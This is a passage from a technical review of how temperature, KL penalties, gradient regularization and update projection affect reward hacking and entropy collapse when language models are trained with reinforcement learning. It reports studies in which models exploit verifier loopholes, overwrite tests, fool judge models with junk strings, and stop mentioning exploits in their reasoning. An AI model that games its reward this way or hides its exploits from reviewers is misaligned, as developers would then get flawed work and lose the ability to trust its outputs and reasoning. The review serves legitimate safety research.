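The effect of narrower sampling therefore depends on how likely the exploit already is. With two options, lowering the temperature makes an option rarer if its probability is below 50 per cent and more common if it is above. If the exploit is already the most likely behaviour, narrower sampling preserves it, because alternatives that might have scored higher drop out of the samples. In the extreme case, every rollout in a group is the same exploit, and the group gives no learning signal.

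Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on models that had already learned to hack their arithmetic puzzle. The Qwen2.5-7B model whose fine-tuning data included exploits cheated 85.0 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 96.3 per cent of the time when it always took the most likely token, which is the limit of low temperature. Temperature made little difference to Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its own exploit and used it less consistently. These measurements come after training, so they show how lowering the temperature affects an established exploit but don't show how it affects when an exploit first spreads.

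Sampling at a low temperature may hide a rare exploit. It changes how often the exploit is sampled but not the model's weights, so the exploit keeps its original probability at temperature 1 until a training update changes it. An exploit that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses at temperature 1 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 responses. That chance falls to 16 per cent at temperature 0.8 and 1 per cent at 0.6. A developer who trains and tests at a low temperature could therefore pass a model that still produces the exploit once in every 1,000 responses at the ordinary temperature of 1.

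An exploit can also start out rare and become the model's most likely response during a single run. Lowering the temperature at the beginning might keep the exploit out, but if a developer notices it and lowers the temperature only after that change, the next batch would contain more of it.

### Rewarding low entropy itself

Some researchers go beyond limiting exploration and reward the model for being certain. They do this to train without a verifier, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. The certainty reward replaces the task reward instead of accompanying it, so this isn't restraint in the ordinary sense, but it does show what happens when training steadily pushes a model towards narrower output.

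*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four intrinsic rewards with ordinary GRPO, which used test results as the reward. Two of the intrinsic rewards measure how concentrated the whole token distribution is, one uses the probability of the tokens the model wrote, and one uses the gap between the two most likely tokens. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 6,753 programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

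All four rewards helped briefly. The best reached 16.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, at step 30, while ordinary GRPO reached 15.4 per cent at step 100. Then the models began to collapse. By step 100, average responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO, and entropy had fallen by at least 80 per cent. Short answers earned higher certainty scores regardless of the problem's difficulty. The models grew more confident about both correct and incorrect programs, so their confidence predicted correctness less well.

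Jin and colleagues repeated the training at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and it collapsed at all three. The table gives LiveCodeBench accuracy at 0.8 and 1.2.

| Certainty reward | *T* = 0.8, peak and final | *T* = 1.2, peak and final |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 11.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.9%, 12.8% | 15.2%, 11.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.2%, 12.9% | 15.6%, 12.1% |
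| Probability disparity | 15.6%, 13.4% | 15.6%, 11.8% |

The lower-temperature runs ended 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points higher on a test of 279 problems. All four comparisons mildly favour restraint, though each gap is small for a test of that size. Temperature probably mattered so little because the model had no rare trick to discover. Some responses in any group of sixteen are more confident than others, so every update can push the model towards more confidence.

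The results for group size were mixed. With the self-certainty reward, runs with 8 or 12 rollouts per prompt still produced responses of about 3,000 tokens after 70 or 80 steps, while the run with 16 had fallen below 1,000 by step 90. With the other three rewards, runs with smaller groups also collapsed, and final accuracy showed no consistent relationship with group size. Ordinary GRPO didn't collapse with 8, 12 or 16 rollouts, which suggests that the reward caused the collapse more than the amount of sampling did.

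Larger models may tolerate these rewards better. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty scored 41.5 per cent on the same version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 per cent for GRPO, and stayed ahead through step 105. The two methods scored the same on a newer version. Jin and colleagues varied temperature only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its effect on larger models is unknown.

### The missing experiment

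No published experiment appears to have varied temperature, an entropy bonus or group size and measured how the onset of a verifier exploit changes. The gridworld study comes closest, but its entropy bonuses could only widen exploration, and it doesn't report the step at which exploits began in those runs. The CHERRL experiments of Wang and colleagues date the onset carefully and suggest that late exploits take more exploration to discover, but they varied the size of the judge's bonus rather than the breadth of sampling.

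Comparisons between training algorithms don't show whether sampling less widely delays exploits. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They note that exploration can help a model find better hacks. DAPO, whose looser clipping is meant to broaden exploration, had a higher hacking rate than GRPO with a 2-billion-parameter model (67.2 per cent) but a lower one with an 8-billion-parameter model (45.5 per cent). GRPO's rate stayed between 48 and 53 per cent at every size tested. If broader exploration were the main cause of hacking, DAPO should have had the higher rate at every size, and the two algorithms also differ in other ways. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more conservatively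 trained starting models hacked sooner, but those models had almost identical entropies.

A direct test would need few resources, because Lyu and colleagues' set-up already has a small model, exploits of known starting frequency and a hidden check for correct answers. Training copies of one fine-tuned model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 would show whether the exploit's onset moves by as much as the arithmetic predicts, and whether correct answers to hard problems disappear at the same rate. Starting other copies with the exploit already in most of their responses would show whether a lower temperature then speeds the exploit's spread. Every copy would need to be tested at temperature 1. Otherwise, copies trained at lower temperatures might seem to exploit less merely because the test sampled less widely.

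## Keeping the model close to its starting point

A developer can also leave sampling unchanged and limit how far training moves the model, usually with a KL penalty. A rare exploit can still turn up in the samples and earn a reward, but the penalty discourages the model from producing that exploit much more often than it did at the start.

The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of response *y* and π(*y*) is its current probability,

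KL = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses to a prompt. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The best policy for a given β has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(*y*) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

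log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β + constant

where *R*(*y*) is the reward. Taking exponentials of both sides,

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/β)

So the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose that on one prompt the starting model writes a correct answer with probability 0.30, an exploit with probability 0.03 and something the verifier rejects with probability 0.67. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. The multiplier for accepted responses is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) at β = 0.1 and e² (about 7.4) at β = 0.5.

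| | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 9.1% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | under 0.001 | 9.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 9.1% |
| β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 9.1% |

The hack share never changes, because correct answers and exploits earn the same reward and therefore get the same multiplier. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces exploits, but it also eliminates ten correct answers for every exploit. Under this formula, the hack share falls only if the starting model produces fewer exploits relative to correct answers, for instance because the developer filtered exploits out of its fine-tuning data, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

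A strong penalty holds back responses that start out very rare. Suppose the model never solves a hard problem legitimately and produces an exploit once in 100,000 attempts. At β = 0.05, almost all of the optimal policy's responses are exploits. At 0.1, 18 per cent are, and at 0.2, only 0.15 per cent. But a correct solution that started at 1 in 100,000, with no exploit competing, would reach the same percentages. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. It guarantees few exploits only if the starting model rarely produces them and the limit is tight.

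The penalty is easier to justify when the exploit scores higher than honest work, as it may with a judge that awards graded marks. According to *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, the odds between any two responses at the optimum are their starting odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). If a judge gives the exploit in the example 1.2 and the correct answer 1, then at β = 0.1 the exploit has probability 0.42 and the correct answer 0.58. The stronger penalty at β = 0.5 lowers the exploit to 0.10 and raises the correct answer to 0.69.

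A KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if the judge's errors have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. These policies shift a little probability onto responses that are mistakenly given very high scores. Raising the probability of one such response from one in a million to 1 per cent adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, but if its mistaken score is 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. This failure cannot occur with a verifier whose highest score is 1.

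The constant hack share in the table also applies only to each prompt separately. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share can rise over a whole batch, because training adds the most accepted responses on hard prompts, where exploits often make up more of them. Suppose the model produces correct answers with probability 0.78 and exploits with probability 0.02 on an easy prompt, and with probabilities 0.02 and 0.03 on a hard one. The combined hack share starts at about 6 per cent. Under a very weak penalty, nearly every response to both prompts comes to be accepted, and the combined share rises to 31 per cent, although neither prompt's own share has changed. A stronger penalty would slow that rise, mainly by leaving the hard prompt unsolved.

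### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

The formula describes where training would end if the model could adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen built a task small enough to measure this effect exactly. Its 64 prompts are the products of two digits from 2 to 9, and its 100 possible answers are the strings from "00" to "99". For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one designated wrong answer.

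The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer that the verifier would accept. At one extreme, each of the 64 prompts had its own wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 had the same one. The verifier made the same number of errors in both cases. The model, a two-layer network with about 102,000 parameters, first learned from examples, 3 per cent of which gave the designated wrong answers. It then gave the correct product 44 per cent of the time, and its hack share, averaged over prompts, was 0.128. If training followed the formula, that share would not change.

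| Training method | Change in hack share, separate wrong answers | Change in hack share, one shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

Training suppressed wrong answers that only one prompt accepted and, in most set-ups, strongly amplified the wrong answer that every prompt accepted. The +0.028 is an average over ten runs that ended between 0.02 and 0.56, so it is not reliable evidence of either suppression or amplification.

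In a simplified calculation, updates shared across prompts make an answer more likely only if enough of the prompts accept it. With the average reward as the baseline, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 minus the pass rate, and a rejected response has an advantage of minus the pass rate. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "37" on all 64 prompts, half of its responses pass, and each prompt's update affects the others equally. If 8 prompts accept "37", they push its probability up by 8 × 0.5 = 4, while the other 56 push it down by 28. If 48 prompts accept it, the upward push is 24 and the downward push is 8.

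Once the pass rate reaches 90 per cent, the same 48 prompts push "37" up by only 4.8, while the other 16 push it down by 14.4. An exploit that works on most prompts could therefore grow early in training and shrink later, although one that works on every prompt would not be pushed down in this way. Li and colleagues treat the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change, because they found other effects of sharing that were about as large.

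They also gave each prompt its own copy of the network, with the same architecture and starting weights. The link between hack share and the number of prompts accepting a wrong answer almost disappeared, so shared weights caused that link. Suppression also depended on small training steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, even the separate wrong answers became more common, and accuracy in that condition fell to 0.275.

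For example, overwriting the tests works on every programming problem, whereas a wrong program that passes because a test case is missing works on only one. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why some studies find that training amplifies exploits and others find that it only preserves them, but they haven't tested the idea on language models.

Next they added a KL penalty to the version with separate wrong answers. Raising β to 0.3 returned the hack share to its starting value, but accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. With a hack share of 0.128, accuracy could be at most 0.872, so roughly 11 of the 16 percentage points lost came from accepted wrong answers that training would otherwise have suppressed. The rest came from responses that the verifier rejected. The penalty preserved the starting model's mixture of right and wrong answers, which ordinary training would have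 improved.

The same mechanism affects which verifier errors are worth fixing first. Li and colleagues started from a model that had learned both kinds of wrong answer, then corrected the verifier to reject either the one shared by all 64 prompts or the 64 separate ones. Both repairs eliminate one accepted wrong answer per prompt. Fixing the shared error gave an accuracy of 0.987, compared with 0.909 for fixing the separate ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer monitoring only that reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

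### KL penalties on language models

Staying close to the starting point helps when training would otherwise make the model worse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The table gives true accuracy, and its last column shows results for the method they propose in place of the KL penalty.

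| Model and reward | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and lost nearly all its ability to answer correctly. Across these experiments, models produced strings of brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge scored highly. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, probably because the starting model almost never wrote such strings. When the reward came from the rules, which were much harder to fool, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and did not improve the larger model's. The penalty's value depended on how bad the reward was, which a developer may not know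 in advance.

Other experiments found much less protection. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, using as reward the scores of a language-model judge that doesn't reason before scoring. The trained models showed similar reward hacking at every KL strength tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), based on evaluation by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Because this gold-standard evaluator was also a language model, its scores only approximate the true reward.

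A penalty may still delay hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the Anthropic coding experiments with four open models at Britain's AI Security Institute. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and told the models not to use them. All four learned to hack under most of the penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider comparison on Olmo-32B, with strengths up to 0.1, weaker penalties led to hacking sooner and more consistently. This supports the idea that restraint delays exploits, at least when the model already knows them and the restraint limits how far the model moves from its starting point, not how it samples.

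In these runs, the penalty had the unwelcome side effect of making Olmo models mention exploits less often in their reasoning. At a strength of 0.02, they often worked through the programming problem in their reasoning and then submitted an exploit anyway. Hacking rates were similar in the Olmo-7B runs with and without the penalty.

A result in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) suggests one possible cause. GRPO adds up the KL penalty token by token, so changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole line of reasoning. The proof covers training that rewards agreement with the majority answer, but the arithmetic is similar when a model keeps its ordinary reasoning and changes a few lines of code. Adding the penalty may therefore make exploits harder to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

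The penalty in a training program may also differ from the one in the formula. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the effective strength of the same β can vary from prompt to prompt. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used public libraries calculate the penalty's gradient incorrectly, so training with them doesn't optimise the intended objective. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports that, in models trained on a number puzzle, strengthening the KL penalty did not consistently improve or worsen performance.

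### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models, including *AgentMath* and *DAPO*, drop the KL penalty, often because it can limit capability. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how long to reason before answering. It sets β to zero because the starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty for departing from that model would discourage the behaviour the training is meant to produce. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they saw no gain from it.

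Developers may also drop the penalty because they lack the memory for it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems on two H100 graphics processors, which didn't have enough memory to hold both the model in training and the reference model, so it removed the reference model and the penalty.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also abandoned the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks with a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. The KL penalty in those experiments limited drift from the model that had produced the current batch of rollouts, not total distance from the starting model. A developer can therefore use a KL penalty for stability without trying to keep the model near its starting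 point.

### Steering away from sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization as a replacement that lets the model move far from its start. They argue that exploits often sit at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the response, such as removing an odd bracket, makes the score fall sharply. The true reward should vary more smoothly, so a steep peak suggests that the proxy is wrong there. Their method penalises steepness. If *J* is the average proxy reward and ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, training maximises

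*J* − γ‖∇*J*‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. In one set of mathematics experiments this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

Gradient regularization had the highest accuracy in all four GSM8K comparisons, and it beat the KL penalty by 12 points where the unpenalised model had collapsed. It also did best on general instruction-following with a trained reward model. A 3-billion-parameter model's responses beat the reference responses 59.2 per cent of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preferences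 used to train the reward model.

The method may also protect progress on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers tracked accuracy in the categories where the starting model scored below 20 per cent. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in 250 steps, but it fell to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, accuracy reached 15.4 per cent at step 250 and 16.2 per cent at step 1,000. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the aim of preventing reward hacking with little loss of capability.

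Ackermann and colleagues found further evidence that distance from the starting model isn't what matters most when they reset the KL reference to the current model at regular intervals. In theory, after *i* complete rounds the multiplier becomes e^(*i* × reward/β), the same as a single round with a penalty *i* times weaker. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarisation task from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and no fixed penalty matched that. They attribute the gain to the late part of each round, when the gradient shrinks and the model settles into a flatter region. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though, resets made no real difference (82.0 against 82.5 per cent).

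The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses. But language models output discrete tokens, and changing one digit can make a mathematics answer wrong. The method also does not protect against an exploit at a flat optimum, which keeps earning reward when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter such an exploit, but they warn that regularization could encourage it.

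### Restricting the direction of updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of each update. They first measured how much the main direction of change in each weight matrix shifted during training, in runs with and without reward hacking. In the run without hacking, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity fell below 0.1 in the least similar layers of some parts of the network.

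The method starts with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. A standard decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix, and the method keeps the top one, five or ten. During reinforcement learning, it projects every gradient onto those directions, giving the most weight to the strongest, and discards the rest of the gradient.

The researchers tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. All runs included a KL penalty of 0.001. With ordinary training, the proxy reward still rose close to 0.9 within about 50 steps. This fits the formula, since a penalty that weak allows almost any change that increases the reward. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole. SAM is another method that favours flat optima.

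| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization slowed the collapse here but didn't prevent it. A loophole in the prompt may be the flat kind of exploit, because a model that has learned to use it can do so reliably across problems. Projection kept the true reward above 0.5 after both passes. With five or ten directions, it peaked higher than any other method, and with one direction it peaked only slightly below SAM, so projection caused little or no loss of capability on this task.

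However, the comparison ends early, after two passes, which is about 190 steps judging by the batch sizes Deng and colleagues give. They describe the versions with five and ten directions as free of hacking only until step 200, while the version with one direction stayed free of hacking for all 400 steps. Fewer directions delay exploits longer but leave the model less room to learn. Deng and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing the number to future work.

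Projection also needs training data that the developer knows to be clean, which a KL penalty doesn't require. The clean examples indicate which changes belong to the intended task, whereas a KL penalty treats an accepted exploit and an accepted solution alike if they start out equally likely. A skill that the clean examples don't exercise may lie outside the permitted directions. The test covered one model and one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

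## What reasoning loses when exploration is cut

The fourth premise in the case for restraint is that the capability lost to narrower sampling is worth less than the harm avoided. Most evidence on the size of that loss comes from researchers who widen exploration in the hope of improving models' reasoning. Their comparisons show roughly what a developer gives up by leaving exploration as it is. A developer who narrows it might lose more.

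### Entropy collapse

Ordinary training narrows exploration even if the developer sets no restraint. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while validation scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

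Entropy falls because the responses a model already favours are usually the ones that earn reward. Suppose a model chooses one approach with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the common approach succeeds and an update raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare approach succeeds and an update raises its probability to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for a simple policy-gradient update:

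change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × *A*)

where η is the learning rate, π is a token's probability and *A* is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and it stayed positive throughout their training. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was better founded. A few tokens do most of the work. In the first step for Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens contributed 5.65 each on average, against 0.003 for all tokens. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked a similar formula on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them.

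Low entropy leaves more groups without a learning signal and also shrinks the updates when the rewards do differ. Training changes a token's probability *p* through its logit, and the gradient of log *p* with respect to that logit is 1 − *p*, so it falls from 0.5 for a token at 0.5 to 0.01 for a token at 0.99. A rare token would have a large gradient, but the model seldom samples one. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) shows more generally that, without entropy control, policy entropy limits the size of the gradient.

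The loss of exploration compounds, because the more often a model samples its most likely approach, the more often it reinforces that approach. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. Testing a model on problems like those in its training set may not reveal the lost capability. In Chen, Han and colleagues' *EEPO* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B kept improving on such problems as its entropy collapsed, while its accuracy on AMC 2023, a separate competition, dropped.

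### A predictable ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve relates entropy and score within each run:

score = −*a* × e^*H* + *b*

where *H* is policy entropy averaged over tokens, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the run. At zero entropy the formula gives *b* − *a*, the highest score the run can reach.

If *a* is 20 and *b* is 65, in percentage points, the score is 10.6 at an entropy of 1, 32.0 at 0.5 and 42.9 at 0.1. It rises as entropy falls and stops improving at 45, when entropy reaches zero. A run that has reached an entropy of 0.1 therefore has only about two points left to gain, however long it continues.

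Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict performance over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that its constants depend on the model and the data. But they don't consider the curve universal, because researchers who used other models, or trained on responses from outside the current policy, had seen different entropy patterns.

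Under the law, the score along a fitted curve is highest at zero entropy, so adding entropy without changing the curve would lower the score. A method that adds entropy can raise the score only by moving the run to a better curve, for instance by keeping alternatives available until the model has learned which of them work.

An entropy bonus often fails to do this. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than other baselines. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy but lowered the score. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes very high entropy as harmful because random variation swamps the gradient, so training can no longer credit the choices that led to success.

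*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bonus added randomness by making the model more likely to produce irrelevant words, such as "cost" and "fine", in mathematical arguments. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 23.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with the bonus and 48.6 per cent without it.

### What wider settings gain

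Other researchers have raised the same settings that a developer restraining exploration would lower. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. Only the two scores within each row are comparable, because the benchmarks and training recipes differ between studies.

| Wider setting | Model and study | Ordinary GRPO | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Qwen2.5-3B, Chen, Han and colleagues | 21.0 | 21.5 |
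| More rollouts per prompt | Qwen2.5-3B, Chen, Han and colleagues | 21.0 | 23.2 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Qwen2.5-3B, Chen, Han and colleagues | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Qwen2.5-32B, Cui and colleagues | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Qwen3-14B, Huang and colleagues | 51.1 | 56.2 |
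| Larger entropy bonus | Qwen2.5-3B, Chen, Han and colleagues | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Entropy bonus | Qwen3-14B, Huang and colleagues | 57.4 | 50.4 |

Apart from the failed bonus, the gains range from 0.2 to 5.1 points. They probably overstate the benefit of the wider settings somewhat, because Chen, Han and colleagues tried several values of each setting and kept the best, and Huang and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint. Raising the temperature, the most direct control on sampling, gained only half a point. Lowering it could lose more than that, since a model may already be near the best temperature and do much worse above or below it.

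Clipping limits how far a training update can raise or lower a token's probability, and the two limits affect exploration differently. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied them separately while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Loosening the limit on increases raised entropy, as intended in DAPO. Tightening the limit on decreases also kept entropy higher, because the probabilities of rare tokens in failed responses could not fall as far. A developer who tightens both limits may therefore narrow exploration less than expected.

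Methods that act on particular tokens or rollouts have raised scores more than most general settings have. KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, penalises changes only to the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2 per cent of the total. It raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model gained about 15 points on each of two AIME competitions. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more ability from pre-training that collapse had kept it from using.

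Huang and colleagues protect unlikely words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. GRPO tends to eliminate these words because they often appear in failed responses. The method first discards as noise any token less than 2 per cent as likely as the most likely one. It then limits how far training can suppress the remaining unlikely tokens when a response fails. Compared with GRPO, with both making one update per batch, the method raised the average score from 57.4 to 60.2 for Qwen3-14B and from 48.6 to 52.5 for Qwen2.5-32B. Without the noise filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed.

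The same researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours, and training remained stable. They ended the comparison runs at about 800 steps, or earlier if a run collapsed. The long run therefore shows that exploration can last, but not how far an ordinary run of the same length would have fallen behind.

EEPO, developed by Chen, Han and colleagues, changes how rollouts are sampled. The model first produces four of its eight rollouts, and if entropy is low, a temporary update makes those four less likely. The altered model then produces the other four. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's average from 21.0 to 26.1, more than any of the general settings in the same study. About 70 per cent of that gain came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 30.3 to 45.0 per cent. The gains on two larger benchmarks were 1.1 and 1.4 points.

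### Gains at one attempt and at many

None of those averages shows what a model can find in many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, measured both. They add a small amount to each token's advantage according to the entropy *H* at that point in the response:

new advantage = *A* + min(0.4 × *H*, |*A*|/2)

A token chosen at an entropy of 1 gets an advantage of 1.4 instead of 1 in a successful response, and −0.6 instead of −1 in a failed one. The second term in the formula keeps the addition from turning a penalty into a reward. Entropy is often high at words that connect steps of an argument and in sentences where the model checks its work, so these get the largest additions.

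The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B before training, after GRPO and after GRPO with the entropy term. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | pass@1: start, GRPO, entropy term | Many attempts: start, GRPO, entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (*k* = 256) | 2.2, 10.7, 11.8 | 50.0, 50.0, 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 (*k* = 256) | 5.2, 11.9, 12.6 | 66.7, 46.7, 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 (*k* = 128) | 28.3, 55.6, 57.8 | 90.4, 91.6, 91.6 |
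| MATH500 (*k* = 16) | 54.4, 55.3, 58.5 | 88.8, 65.4, 74.0 |

The entropy term added between 0.7 and 3.2 points at pass@1, and up to 10 points when the model had many attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, ordinary GRPO gained less than one point at pass@1 but lost more than 23 at pass@16, a loss that a developer looking only at pass@1 would have missed.

These results don't hold for every model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, GRPO raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 70.0 to 83.3 per cent, and adding the entropy term reduced it to 80.0. Each AIME set contains only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is a single problem.

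The more successful run, which used the entropy term, also ended with less entropy. At step 2,000 its entropy was 0.17, compared with 0.34 for the GRPO baseline. The method strengthened uncertain choices that led to success, and the model then became confident about them. A developer who judged exploration by final entropy would have wrongly concluded that the baseline was exploring more.

### Solutions that training puts out of reach

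In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the models they started from. They sampled up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some logic puzzles and games. They then counted the problems that only the starting model solved and those that only the trained model solved.

One of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B, began as a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent. Yet its second version could no longer solve 175 problems that the starting model could, and it solved only 48 that the starting model could not. The larger models lost fewer problems.

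| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | −5.0% |
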